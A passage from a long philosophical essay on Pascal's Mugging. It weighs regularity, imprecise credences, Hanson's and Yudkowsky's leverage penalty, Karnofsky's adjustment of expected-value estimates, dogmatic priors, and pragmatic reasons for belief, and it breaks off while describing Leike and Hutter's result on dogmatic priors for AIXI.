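Infinitesimals don't guarantee regularity in every case. Mancosu and Massas (2023) proved in *Totality, Regularity, and Cardinality in Probability Theory* that if there are at least as many possibilities as numbers available to serve as probabilities, you can't give every set of possibilities a probability and reserve zero for the impossible. You can add more numbers, but an opponent can then describe a larger set of possibilities, in what Hájek calls a kind of arms race. The mugger's argument doesn't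 require regularity in every case, because his possible promises form a list of one life, two lives, three lives and so on. You could give them ordinary positive probabilities of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on.

You might instead have an imprecise credence, which covers a range. If Pascal's credence runs from 0 to 10⁻¹⁶, an offer of 10¹⁸ happy days is worth between 0 and 100 units to him. His wallet is worth 1, so the calculation no longer shows that he should hand it over. But this works only because the range includes zero. If it started at 10⁻³⁰, the mugger could offer 10³² days, which would be worth at least 100 units throughout the range. Hájek and Jackson describe the same dispute over Pascal's Wager. Hájek argues that the Wager fails for anyone whose range of credences in God includes zero. Susanna Rinard replies that if God's existence is contingent, regularity excludes such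 a range as well.

Or Pascal might have no credence in Operators at all, not even zero, as with a coin about which he knows nothing. He would then have nothing to multiply by the number of days, so the expected utility of paying would be undefined. He couldn't compare it with the value of his wallet, so he would have no argument for paying or for refusing.

These options are less unusual than they look, because Hájek proved in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* that every assignment of probabilities has uncountably many "trouble spots", which are genuine possibilities whose probability is zero, infinitesimal, vague or missing. His theorem doesn't imply that the mugger's claim is one of them.

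Another defence of assigning zero probability appeals to what credences are. A commenter on the forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* objects that powerful demons might be behind everything we see, so nothing deserves a credence of exactly 0 or 100 percent. The post's author replies with the statistician Leonard Savage's view that credences describe how a person chooses. Having a higher credence in rain than in snow means preferring a prize if it rains to the same prize if it snows. On this view, someone who gives the mugger's claim zero credence is only describing how they will act on it, not calling it inconceivable.

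But Savage's test can also show that your credence isn't zero. Suppose you can choose between getting $100 if the mugger is an Operator and getting $100 if a fair coin lands heads 60 times in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 10¹⁸. If you prefer to bet on the mugger, your credence that he is an Operator is higher than that, whether or not you pay him. The test stops working at much smaller probabilities. Nobody has settled preferences between a bet on 10³⁰ heads in a row and a bet on 10⁴⁰, so on Savage's view there may be no fact about exactly how small your credence in the mugger's full promise is.

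### Does the minimum depend on the amount?

The mugger needs his victim's credence in his claim to stay fixed while he raises his offer. Any fixed minimum above zero is enough, even Kokotajlo's decimal with 4 × 10⁶⁵ zeros, because he can always name a number large enough to outweigh it.

The argument from possible conversion sets a minimum probability only for claims the evidence would convince you of, and the mugger's number might not be one of them. After several days in other dimensions, you would have seen portals, aliens and perhaps a few thousand rescued people. You would have seen exactly the same if the mugger had saved 10²⁰ people and exaggerated. So you could consistently believe in the portals and reject the number, as the listener in *Pascal's Muggle* does.

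Everyone has to take the listener's position on almost every number. Suppose no experience has a likelihood ratio above a billion. For any experience to convince you that the mugger will save exactly a given number of people, that claim would need a prior of at least about one in a billion. At most one such claim can be true, so their priors can't add up to more than 1, and only about a billion of them can have a prior that high. For all the other numbers, no evidence would be enough. Kokotajlo accepts that the probability depends on the number. His mugger names an enormous number at the start, instead of waiting to hear your credence and then choosing a number large enough to outweigh it, and relies on your admitting that your credence isn't correspondingly small.

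Your credence in the mugger's claim could fall as the number rises, but too slowly to justify keeping the five dollars. Under the Solomonoff prior it does fall too slowly, because a short program can produce 3^^^^3.

If the mugger can do anything and keeps all his promises, the amount he promises makes no difference to whether he will deliver it. If you accept regularity and think this hypothesis is possible, you must give it some fixed credence above zero, and that sets a minimum for every promise. Bostrom's mugger gets Pascal to name such a credence before he makes his offer. But the offer is also evidence. If liars are ten times as likely as real Operators to promise 10¹⁸ days, hearing that promise should cut Pascal's odds that the mugger is an Operator to a tenth. To keep his wallet however high the offer goes, Pascal's credence would have to fall at least as fast as the offers rise,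 by a factor of ten for every zero the mugger adds. Neither regularity nor the argument from possible conversion rules this out, but Pascal would need some reason to think that large promises are that much less believable.

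## May a claim be given a lower prior because its stakes are high?

Pascal could keep his wallet if he had a reason to find a promise less believable in proportion to its size. The economist Robin Hanson suggested one in 2007, in response to Yudkowsky's original post. His reason was that few people could be in the position the mugger says Pascal is in.

### The leverage penalty

Suppose a world contains N people, and one of them can decide what happens to all the others. If all you know is that you are one of the N, the probability that you are the one with the power is 1/N, as if you held one ticket in a lottery with N tickets. The mugger is therefore asking you to believe two things: that such a world exists, and that you are the person in it on whom everything depends. If the probability of the first is *q*, the probability of both is *q*/N, and the expected number of lives at stake is

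(*q*/N) × N = *q*

The N cancels out, and since *q* can't be more than 1, your five dollars will save at most one life in expectation. The mugger therefore gains nothing by adding arrows to his number. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference page *Pascal’s Mugging* gives the rule of thumb that there is roughly a 1 in 10ⁿ chance that someone will have the power to affect 10ⁿ people.

Yudkowsky named this the leverage penalty in *Pascal's Muggle*, where he also allowed for shared responsibility. If up to ten people can jointly decide someone's fate, and each person's fate can be decided up to ten times, a randomly chosen agent has at most a 100/N chance of holding such power over N people. The expected number of lives at stake is then at most 100, however large N is.

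On this argument, the improbable thing is being the person who controls enormous stakes, not the stakes themselves. A passer-by who overhears the mugger should have about as low a prior as you do, even though she has no power over anyone's fate, because only a handful of the N people can be standing next to the one who does. If the penalty applied only to you, she would be free to believe the mugger, and you could then pay him on her advice.

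The argument is less convincing when the mugger's offer doesn't involve people. Suppose he offers 3^^^3 paperclips to an agent that values only paperclips. Paperclips don't make decisions, so the agent has no obvious reason to think it might have been one of them. Yudkowsky answers by counting every point in the network of causes and effects, whether or not it is an agent, since only a few points can have a unique influence over N others. But it is less clear why an agent should reason as though it could have been a paperclip.

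The argument also requires a finite number of people. Gwern's essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* points out that in a universe with infinitely many people, each could be in a position to affect N others. Yudkowsky limits his argument to finite worlds and suspects that any problem with infinite ones comes from infinity itself.

### How much evidence would overcome it?

Gwern also objects that the penalty makes solutions to ordinary large problems seem far too unlikely. Any remedy for global warming would affect everyone who lives over the coming centuries. If the prior probability of affecting N people is 1/N, the prior probability that humanity can do anything about global warming is one in hundreds of billions, or even trillions.

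But this is only a prior, and evidence can overcome it. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds. It takes about 40 bits to bring a prior of one in a trillion to even odds, and about 166 bits to do the same for a claim to affect 10⁵⁰ lives, because 2¹⁶⁶ is roughly 10⁵⁰. You can get that much evidence in a few minutes by flipping a fair coin 166 times and writing down the results. You will rightly be confident of the sequence you recorded, even though its prior probability was about 10⁻⁵⁰.

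Yudkowsky gives an example in which the galaxies within our reach could one day support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and whether they ever do depends on the hundred billion or so people who have lived on Earth so far. He puts the prior probability of being one of those people at about 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome. You can get that evidence by looking around the room, because hardly anyone else would be having experiences like yours. About 23 more bits would then establish that you are one of the 10,000 people on Earth who do most to protect that future.

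The mugger would find it much harder to convince you that he can save 10⁵⁰ lives. If you misread or hallucinated the coin flips, you could have written down any of 2¹⁶⁶ sequences, so a mistake is very unlikely to produce that particular one. You are much more likely to hallucinate a portal. If the chance of that is one in a billion, as estimated earlier, seeing the portal can raise a prior of 10⁻⁵⁰ only to about 10⁻⁴¹.

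Yudkowsky warns against applying this kind of doubt to only one side. Someone might accept a prior of one in a million without question, then dismiss all the evidence against it because many deluded people think they are important. Further evidence could not change their mind, because a deluded person might imagine that too. Yudkowsky says the same reasoning would require you to conclude that you are deluded about living on Earth.

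For the mugger's larger numbers, however, no one could receive enough evidence to overcome the low prior. If your eyes send your brain a million bits a second for a century, you will receive about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits. Suppose each bit has at least a one in a trillion chance of being wrong, so that none can have a likelihood ratio much above a trillion. The ratio for your whole life is then at most about 10 to the power of 4 × 10¹⁶. Yudkowsky allows a much larger ratio, 10^10^26, but even this is tiny compared with a googolplex, let alone 3^^^3. He calls someone who holds such a prior a Pascal's Muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

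The Muggle can dismiss the man with the portal as a liar. But a few days later in Yudkowsky's story, a colleague at the physics institute where the Muggle works bursts in with simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. The Muggle works out that if the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create about a googolplex people. We could prevent this by destroying ourselves first, so the equations imply that we can affect a googolplex people, and the Muggle rejects them as too improbable. This is a more serious problem than the mugger, because the Muggle is rejecting the kind of theory that scientists hope to find.

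The penalty leaves the Muggle one way to accept the equations. It applies to the combination of a vast population and a special place in it, so the Muggle could believe that the population exists but doubt that their own place in it is special. The Muggle might be one of a far larger number of people who are dreaming or simulating an early human's life, rather than an actual early human. Yudkowsky says that, in general, your picture of the universe has to make your experiences at least as rare as your influence is large.

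### Paying without believing

Yudkowsky later noticed that a Muggle might pay the mugger anyway. Before the portal opens, the probability that he will save 3^^^3 people is about 1/3^^^3. If the portal is a billion times more likely to appear if he is telling the truth, the probability rises to 10⁹/3^^^3. Multiplying by 3^^^3 lives gives

(10⁹/3^^^3) × 3^^^3 = 10⁹

An expected billion lives is worth five dollars. The result would be the same if the mugger had offered to save 3^^^4 people, because the value of paying depends only on the strength of his evidence. So the Muggle ignores a stranger with only a story and pays one who can tear open the sky, which seems reasonable.

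But this reasoning makes Yudkowsky nervous, and he finds it suspiciously clever. The Muggle pays while almost certain that the money will do no good. Suppose the mugger adds that if he is telling the truth about the number, a particular long shot will win tomorrow's horse race. Many people who had just seen the portal would slightly raise their estimate of the horse's chances. The Muggle would have no reason to, since a credence of 10⁹/3^^^3 is too small to affect any ordinary bet. Anyone who paid probably wouldn't really have such a low credence.

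Yudkowsky says he would refuse at first, on the grounds that the probability must be around 1/3^^^3 or less. If the sky then opened, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong, rather than just multiply his odds by a billion. He would hand over the five dollars and listen carefully to what the mugger said about estimating probabilities. In his view, someone with good priors would almost never see strong evidence for a hypothesis they had singled out in advance and assigned a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so if that happens, the prior was probably a mistake.

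The mugger can object that if Yudkowsky already knows how he would react to the portal, he should take the story seriously now. This is the argument from possible conversion again, and Yudkowsky replies that evidence has to be seen, not just imagined. He admits that this is incoherent, but argues that a mind with limited computing power can't avoid some incoherence. For example, you might give a mathematical theorem a 50 percent chance of being true, then raise it to 91 percent when someone points out a lemma that seems to imply it, even though the lemma was true all along.

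This comparison works only up to a point. You change your mind about the theorem as soon as you think of the lemma, but according to Yudkowsky you shouldn't change your mind about the portal until you see one, even though you have now thought about it in some detail. If limited computing power justified ignoring the possibility, it is hard to see why it still does after you have worked out what you would believe.

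Yudkowsky was not satisfied either. He called the problem "semi-open" and later changed this to "wide-open". He still thought some kind of leverage penalty was necessary, and that Hanson's reason for it was by far the best he had heard.

### Why the penalty needs company

A penalty of 1/N is not enough to make expected utility converge. If you gave a probability of exactly 1/N to being able to save N people, for every N, your probabilities would be 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which add up to infinity instead of at most 1. The sum is still infinite if you start at N = 3^^^3. The expected number of lives saved is also infinite, because each possibility contributes one life.

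Yudkowsky's solution combines the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity. A hypothesis that takes *k* bits to describe and lets you save N people then has a prior of about 2⁻ᵏ/N. It adds about 2⁻ᵏ to the expected number of lives saved, and these terms have a finite sum. Like the speed prior, this prior has no computable floor, so de Blanc's proof of divergence does not apply.

He also uses a bargaining example to show why a prior of 1/N is too high. If the probability that the mugger will save 3^^^3 people is 1/3^^^3, you are being offered one expected life for five dollars. You could instead offer him a penny to save 1/500 as many people. The 1/N rule makes this 500 times as likely, so you would get one expected life for a penny. With the complexity penalty, both offers are worth far less than a life.

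This example also creates a problem for *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*. Gwern agrees that the probability must shrink at least as fast as the reward grows. He prefers exactly the same rate, which he calls linear. If the probability shrank faster, the agent might refuse the mugger's single request for $20 but accept 2,000 requests for a penny each, though the totals are the same. He argues that a linear prior would treat the two cases alike.

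Under a linear prior, an offer's probability falls in proportion to its size, so every offer has the same expected value. Suppose that value is $1. The agent will refuse to pay $20 for one large offer, but the mugger can still collect $20 by splitting it into 2,000 smaller offers at a penny each. Splitting the deal makes no difference only if the probability doesn't depend on the size of the offer, and in that case the mugger wins anyway. A better defence is to judge the 2,000 requests together as one large promise.

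A prior is supposed to describe the world, so Yudkowsky also asks whether any possible reality would match the combined penalty. The best he can suggest is a multiverse in which each universe gets a share of existence according to its simplicity, then divides that share among everything in it. A person in a universe of 3^^^3 people would be correspondingly less real. He calls what is divided "magical reality fluid", a deliberately silly name meant to remind him that he is confused about it.

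### Are you a random person?

Hanson's lottery treats you as a random draw from all the people in your world, which philosophers call the self-sampling assumption. Under a rival view, the self-indication assumption, your existence also counts as evidence for worlds with more people, in proportion to how many there are. Suppose a fair coin has determined whether one person or two people exist, and you find that you exist. The two worlds remain equally likely under self-sampling, but under self-indication the world with two people has a probability of 2/3.

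The leverage penalty depends heavily on this choice, because under self-indication a world with N people gets N times as much weight, which exactly cancels the 1/N chance that you are the person with the power. The LessWrong post *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior* argues that people who value every life equally should bet as self-indication implies. If everyone in the coin example bets that there are two people, two people win when this is true and only one loses when it is false, so the bet is worth making at odds of up to 2 to 1.

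The penalty can return in another form, though. If you consider a world in which N people exist and one meets an honest Matrix Lord, you should also consider a world with N people, no Matrix Lords, and con men who approach people at the usual rate. If one person in ten billion meets a con man, the second world contains N/10¹⁰ people who are being lied to, compared with one person in the first who is being told the truth. A larger N therefore makes it more likely that you are one of the people being lied to.

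The post then adds a world of N² people, where N of them meet real Matrix Lords who each control N lives. The people told the truth in this world outnumber the victims in the previous one. But there could also be a world of N² people with only con men, then one of N³ people with N² honest Matrix Lords, and so on. Whether you should pay depends on where you stop, just as the running total of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … alternates between 1 and 0. The leverage argument doesn't make the expected number of people finite, so for anyone who values lives without limit, the expected utility of paying is again undefined.

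### Adjusting a rough estimate

Another reason to doubt large promises is that they are usually bad estimates. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued this in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was criticizing donors who chose charities by multiplying several guesses together and taking the answer at face value, rather than responding to the mugger.

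He starts with restaurant reviews. Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with 3 reviews averaging 5. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate used a formula that in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. The same formula gives the first restaurant about 4.70 and the second only 3.97. The fewer reviews there are, the closer the score stays to the average.

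Karnofsky treats the value of an action in the same way. Suppose you expect from experience that the values of your possible actions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread.) Someone then estimates that paying the mugger has a value of X. Because the estimate is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, Karnofsky gives its error a standard deviation of X, and therefore a variance of X².

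When both the prior and the error follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives a new bell curve. Its mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance. The prior mean, 0, has a weight of 1, and the estimate, X, has a weight of 1/X²:

(1 × 0 + (1/X²) × X) / (1 + 1/X²) = (1/X) / (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1)

When X is 1, the adjusted value is 0.5. When X is 10 it is about 0.1, and when X is 1,000 it is about 0.001. Once X is above 1, a larger claim makes the action worth less. Someone who tries to be cautious by assuming that the estimate is 99.99 percent likely to be worthless still gets a value of 0.0001X. When X is a million, that value is 100, while Karnofsky's adjusted value is about one millionth.

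The leverage penalty lowers the probability of each hypothesis so that the expected value stays level as N grows, while Karnofsky adjusts a single estimate and the expected value falls. He doesn't need a separate penalty because his bell curve already makes very valuable actions much less likely than a 1/N prior would. The probability that an action has a value of 10 or more is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, and for 40 or more it is about 10⁻³⁴⁹.

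The result also depends on the error growing with the claim. If the standard deviation of the error were 10 for every estimate, the adjusted value would be X/101, and the mugger could win by raising X. Wilder claims are plausibly less reliable, but this is an assumption about muggers that doesn't follow from the formula.

The philosopher Toby Ord agreed that one should adjust estimates using a prior, but he objected in the comments that neither a bell curve nor a log-normal curve (a bell curve for the logarithm of the value) is the right shape for Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky replied that he found these curves more reasonable for such cases than Ord did, and that most of his argument didn't depend on them. But the curves do look like a poor fit for the mugger's offer. He will either keep his promise or not, so nearly all the probability belongs at 0 and the rest at X, with none in between.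 The expected value is then X multiplied by the probability that he is honest, which leaves open how that probability depends on X.

It is also unclear how much you can learn from ordinary experience about Operators of the Seventh Dimension. Someone who judged everything by the actions they had already taken would be too slow to believe in anything unprecedented. Karnofsky had more confidence in his intuitions than in the formula, and said he would probably still object to literal estimates even if the formula proved flawed.

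### Planning for your own mistakes

In Russell's dialogue, Pascal's friend Arnauld tries to protect him by considering a different kind of error. Pascal might misjudge the probability the next time he is mugged, so Arnauld asks how he should plan for that mugging. Arnauld doesn't dispute that Pascal should maximize expected utility.

They begin with a simple model. Half of all muggers have a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ of being honest, given how they look, and the other half have a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Pascal can't tell them apart, so his guess about which kind he is facing is no better than a coin flip. Whatever he guesses, the average probability of honesty is

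½ × 10⁻¹⁶ + ½ × 10⁻²⁰ = 5.005 × 10⁻¹⁷

Suppose the mugger sets his offer so that, by Pascal's own estimate, handing over a wallet worth 1 unit brings an expected 1.5 units. If Pascal puts the probability that the mugger will deliver at 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. At the average probability, these are worth only about 0.75 units, so Pascal should plan to refuse. If Pascal puts the probability at 10⁻²⁰, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which are worth about 7,500 units at the average probability. Pascal should therefore plan to pay the muggers he finds less trustworthy.

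Pascal protests that if his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and stick to the average. Arnauld agrees for this model, but says that in real life Pascal's impressions of people aren't completely worthless, so he should give them some weight, and he may well misjudge how much.

In Arnauld's more realistic model, Pascal's errors follow a bell curve in orders of magnitude, so he is as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low. (Formally, the scale is the logarithm of the odds, which for tiny probabilities is almost the same as the logarithm of the probability.) This inflates expected utilities even though the errors are symmetric on that scale, because guessing too high adds more than guessing too low takes away. For example, the average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, nearly four times the middle value.

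In Arnauld's example, Pascal's prior for the true probability has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and his estimation errors have a standard deviation of three. Arnauld concludes that if Pascal puts the probability that a mugger is honest at 10⁻¹², he should divide that estimate by 225. He should then refuse an offer whose expected return, under his original estimate, is 100 times the value of his wallet, but accept one where it is 1,000 times.

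The dialogue centres Pascal's prior on 10⁻¹⁶, but the factor of 225 requires a centre of 10⁻²⁰. Under Karnofsky's weighting, the prior has a variance of 4 and the estimate a variance of 9, so the prior gets 9/13 of the weight and the estimate 4/13. With the prior centred on an exponent of −20 and the estimate at −12, the weighted average is about −17.5. The bias towards high values then multiplies the expected probability by about 1,500, which gives roughly 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, or 10⁻¹² divided by about 225. With a centre of −16, the expected probability would be about 2.6 × 10⁻¹², and Pascal should raise his estimate slightly instead of cutting it.

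In both versions, Pascal should lower estimates that are high enough and raise ones that are low enough. With the centre at 10⁻²⁰, he should multiply an estimate of 10⁻²⁰ by about 1,500, so he should pay a mugger whose offer seems worth only a thousandth of his wallet. Pascal resolves to turn away muggers who seem especially honest and to pay those who seem surprisingly suspicious, even for people who claim to be magicians from another dimension. He would pay the suspicious ones because an unusually low estimate is probably too low, while the mugger has set his offer as if the estimate were correct. Arnauld admits that the plan does not completely reassure him.

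The adjustment is always finite, so some offer will still be large enough to persuade Pascal to hand over his wallet. Russell's model is more useful where nobody is choosing the payoff to exploit you. A donor who compares mosquito nets with a far more speculative project has to estimate the project's chance of success, and if that chance is very small, errors of this kind will tend to make the project look better than it is.

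### Assuming the penalty from the start

You could also adopt the penalty without deriving it from anything. Before looking at any evidence, you assign less probability to a hypothesis the more your actions would matter if it were true, and you assign zero to any hypothesis in which you could affect an infinite amount of utility. Philosophers call this response dogmatic, usually as a criticism.

A dogmatic prior wouldn't rule out every long shot. In a close election with N voters, your vote might have about a 1/N chance of deciding the result, which would affect N people. You can have good evidence for both figures, so the prior gives you no reason not to vote. The prior does block the argument that a claim's probability can't be *that* small because you can't rule the claim out. But if the penalty grows as fast as the stakes, without limit, someone who holds the prior will be as unable as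 the Muggle to believe the physicist's equations.

The main charge against dogmatism is motivated reasoning. You are supposed to form your beliefs from evidence and then use them to decide what to do, but the dogmatist starts with a decision they don't like and works back to a belief that avoids it. Hanson's argument avoids this charge because its reason for the low prior doesn't depend on wanting to keep the five dollars.

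A dogmatist can reply that Occam's razor has no better justification. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If you began by treating every possible sequence of 100 flips as equally likely, the next flip is still 50–50, because 99 heads followed by another head was as likely as 99 heads followed by a tail. To expect another head, you must have favoured simple patterns before the first flip. You can't defend this by pointing out that simple patterns have worked well in the past, because that assumes the past is a guide to the future, which is what's in question. We use Occam's razor because we couldn't learn anything without some assumption of the kind. The dogmatist asks why the same sort of justification isn't enough for a penalty that lets us make decisions.

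This reply may prove less than it seems to, because many other assumptions would also let us learn. You could favour simple hypotheses but give one particular complicated hypothesis a high prior for no reason. If usefulness is the only justification for Occam's razor, there is little reason to reject this variant. The same defence would then support arbitrary exceptions equally well, so it does little to help a penalty that already looks like one.

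Occam's razor is also harder to avoid than the dogmatic penalty. Anyone who wants to learn from experience has to favour some hypotheses over others before seeing the evidence, and so needs something like Occam's razor. Only someone who sets no limit on how valuable an outcome can be and insists on maximizing expected utility needs the dogmatic penalty, and they could change either of those commitments instead.

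## Can a promised payoff be a reason to adopt a prior?

A dogmatist gives a hypothesis a low prior because of what it would otherwise oblige them to do. A mugger could use the same kind of reasoning to argue for a higher prior. Suppose he claims no powers but offers you a prior identical to yours, except that it includes a 10⁻²⁰ chance that handing him five dollars will bring you an incredible reward. The new prior is internally consistent, and no evidence contradicts it. If you adopted it, paying him would be the best thing you could do. He says the reward therefore obliges you to adopt it.

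He is right that such a small change could make you pay, at least if your utility is unbounded. But the reward gives you no reason to make the change.

### How small a change is enough

Suppose that under your present prior, paying is worse than refusing by D units of utility, while under the new hypothesis it is better by M. You mix the hypothesis into your prior with weight e, which leaves a weight of 1 − e for everything you believed before. Paying now has the higher expected utility when

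eM > (1 − e)D

This derivation and the others below that name no author are not from the literature, but this one needs little more than the definition of expected utility. If D is 5 and e is 10⁻²⁰, M must exceed 5 × 10²⁰ − 5. A promise of 10²¹ units is enough, because it adds 10 units to the expected value of paying, while the likely loss of the money subtracts only about 5.

The two priors are almost identical. Mixing in the hypothesis changes the probability of any event by at most e, so your fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains would change by no more than 10⁻²⁰ dollars. Yet you should refuse under one prior and pay under the other. With unbounded utility this can happen however small e is, because some possible outcome is always good enough to outweigh its small probability. Even knowing your probabilities to a thousand decimal places may therefore not determine whether you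 should pay.

Statisticians have studied the same problem outside Pascal's Mugging. *Robust Bayesian Choice* (Stanca 2023) describes a person who has to guess an unknown number and whose penalty is the square of the error. The best guess is then the mean. Suppose the mean is 0, and the person moves a weight of 1/*n* onto the possibility that the number is *n*². The best guess becomes *n*. For example, a probability of one in a thousand on a million raises the best guess to 1,000. As *n* grows, the altered beliefs approach the original ones, but the best guess grows without limit.

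Stanca credits the example to Kadane and Chuang's *Stable Decision Problems* (1978). They call a problem stable, roughly, if someone who uses slightly wrong probabilities and penalties will still do nearly as well as possible. Guessing an unknown number with a squared penalty is unstable whatever the person's opinion, if the number could lie anywhere on the real line. If the penalty is bounded, the problem is stable with any opinion, provided the penalty also meets a continuity condition that rules out sudden jumps as the unknown number changes.

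If utility has a fixed bound, a small enough change in your prior can't reverse a clear preference. Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and B, and two priors never differ by more than *d* in the probability they assign to any event. Then the expected utility of any action differs by at most B × *d* between them. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) uses this inequality in a proof. With B at 1,000 and *d* at 10⁻²⁰, the difference is at most 10⁻¹⁷, which could tip a near tie but can't turn a disadvantage of 5 units into an advantage. A very high bound gives less protection, since a limit of 10³⁰ still allows the 10²¹ units that the mugger needs.

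Many everyday decisions are stable because the available options limit the stakes. One of Stanca's examples is an investor who divides their savings between a safe asset and a risky one with a bounded return. A slight change in the investor's beliefs then changes the expected utility of the best portfolio only slightly. The mugger's offer has no such limit unless your utility is bounded.

### Why any prior looks good by its own numbers

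The mugger argues that you should change your prior because you would then expect so much from paying. You would, but you could give the same reason for adopting almost any prior. Whatever prior you hold, you will choose the action with the highest expected utility under it. A second stranger could offer you a prior under which keeping the five dollars brings the incredible reward, and a third could offer one that rewards you for hopping home on one leg. All three can make the same argument, so it gives you no reason to prefer any of their priors. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky wondered whether his own refusal came from an instinct to resist arguments that "anyone could make".

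The first stranger can't get ahead of the others by promising more. Suppose a hypothesis never gets less weight for involving a larger reward. Consider the hypotheses that paying will bring you exactly 10 units, 100, 1,000 and so on. If the first has any weight at all, each of the others must have at least as much, so the weights add up to infinity. But only one of these hypotheses can be true, so their weights can't add up to more than 1. In any consistent prior, the weights must therefore eventually shrink towards zero. Shrinking as fast as the rewards grow would stop the ordinary mugging, but consistency doesn't require them to shrink that fast.

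You can also treat the change of prior as an action and ask whether it is worth taking. The only credences you can use to answer this are the ones you have now. Let *c* be your present credence that paying will bring the reward. If you adopt the stranger's prior you will pay, and by your present credences that is worth

*c*M − (1 − *c*)D

The weight e that his prior gives to the reward doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose he promises 10²² units, and your own credence in the promise is 10⁻³⁰. By his prior, you would expect to gain about 95 units by paying, but by yours you would expect to lose almost exactly 5, so adopting his prior would be a mistake. If the formula gave a positive value, you would already have enough reason to pay without his prior.

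The stranger might then ask how sure you are that your own prior is the right one. If you allow a one in a million chance that his is right, and his prior gives the reward a probability of 10⁻²⁰, you already seem to give the reward a probability of at least 10⁻²⁶. A promise of 10²⁷ units would then be enough. A subjective Bayesian can reply that there is no right prior to be uncertain about. This reply isn't open to someone who thinks one prior is correct but doesn't know which. They have to spread their credence over the candidates, which gives them a single mixed prior in which the stranger's hypothesis has some small weight. If their utility is unbounded, he can exploit that weight just as he does in Bostrom's mugging.

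What you should do is less clear when the hypothesis is entirely new to you, because you have no credence in it yet. Pettigrew's work on awareness growth suggests that you can rationally choose from a wide range of weights to give it. The reward still can't guide that choice, for the same reasons as before.

### When you get the reward for believing

The reward matters in a different way if you earn it by believing. In Pascal's Wager, God rewards believers, so coming to believe gives you a chance at the reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* treats taking steps to believe something as an action, which can be worth taking for its results even if the evidence for the belief is poor. Pascal advised people who could not believe to take holy water and have masses said until belief came.

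Hájek and Jackson distinguish this "doxastic" wager from an "acceptance" wager, in which you act as if God exists or make a religious commitment. Bostrom's mugger asks for something closer to an acceptance wager, since he wants Pascal's wallet and doesn't care what Pascal believes.

Suppose another mugger promises you M happy days if you sincerely believe him by midnight. You could try to make yourself believe him by spending the evening rereading his leaflets and avoiding your sceptical friends. Let *c* be your present credence that he will reward you for believing. If he won't, you lose K by going through life with a false belief, including all the money you would give to people with similar stories. The evening is worth it when *c*M > (1 − *c*)K, which is the earlier condition with belief in place of the five dollars. Even if K is equivalent to a million happy days and your credence is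 only 10⁻¹⁶, a promise of more than 10²² happy days would be enough. The mugging now targets your beliefs, and you need the same defences against it as before.

Giving in also leaves you more vulnerable to later muggers than it left Pascal in Bostrom's story. Pascal was just as doubtful afterwards, so the next mugger would have had to make an equally extravagant offer. If you have talked yourself into a credence of one half, the next mugger only needs to offer a little more than twice what he asks you to hand over.

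Philosophers disagree about whether a reward of this kind is a reason for the belief. According to Pamela Hieronymi, a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. If believing that the butler did it would save your life, that bears on whether the belief would be good to have, but not on whether the butler did it. Someone convinced by this consideration would come to believe that it would be good to believe the butler did it, which leaves open whether he did.

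McCormick (2018), in *No kind of reason is the wrong kind of reason*, replies that this doesn't rule out practical considerations. People can treat the fact that a belief would save their life as a sign that it is true. That is probably a very bad inference, but McCormick thinks we can call it a bad reason without needing a separate category for it. McCormick also describes Geoff, a football referee who rules a player offside and sees from both teams' reactions that he may have been wrong. He goes on believing that his call was correct, partly because if he changed his mind, he would keep replaying the incident and judge the rest of the match badly.

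Even if Geoff has a good reason for his belief, his example does little to help the mugger. Geoff can be fairly confident that brooding would spoil his judgment, but the happy days will arrive only if the mugger is honest. You therefore have to multiply them by your credence that he is, whether you call them a reason for belief or a reason to bring a belief about. The *Encyclopedia* would call his offer a truth-dependent argument, since you benefit only if the claim is true. It contrasts this with truth-independent arguments, such as the claim by a character in David Hume's *Dialogues* that even corrupted religion supports morality. The benefit in those arguments doesn't depend on whether the belief is true, so they don't need an enormous reward to make up for a tiny probability.

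The philosopher William James defended some beliefs that go beyond the evidence in his 1896 essay "The Will to Believe". He was answering W. K. Clifford, who thought it always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence because doing so makes people credulous. James pointed out that trust can help to make itself true, as when people cooperate only because each expects the others to do their part. But he defended such beliefs only when the evidence doesn't settle the matter and both options are real candidates for belief, and few people would consider the mugger's story about the Seventh Dimension a real candidate. James also argued only that such beliefs are permissible, whereas the mugger wants to make belief obligatory.

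### A prior that enforces a policy by threat

Even if a payoff is no reason to adopt a prior, the prior you start with can still control what you do. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved this for AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI weights every computable environment with a prior like Solomonoff's and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Later rewards count for less, and the total is scaled so that the value of any plan also lies between 0 and 1.

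Leike and Hutter take any policy that a computer can follow, however foolish. They describe an environment that behaves exactly as AIXI's ordinary prior predicts for as long as the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever does anything else, its reward drops to 0 forever, which they call going to hell. Their "dogmatic prior" gives this environment a weight of ½ and the ordinary mixture of environments a weight of ε/2, for some small ε. This prior still gives every computable environment a positive probability, so it meets the same formal definition as the prior it replaces.

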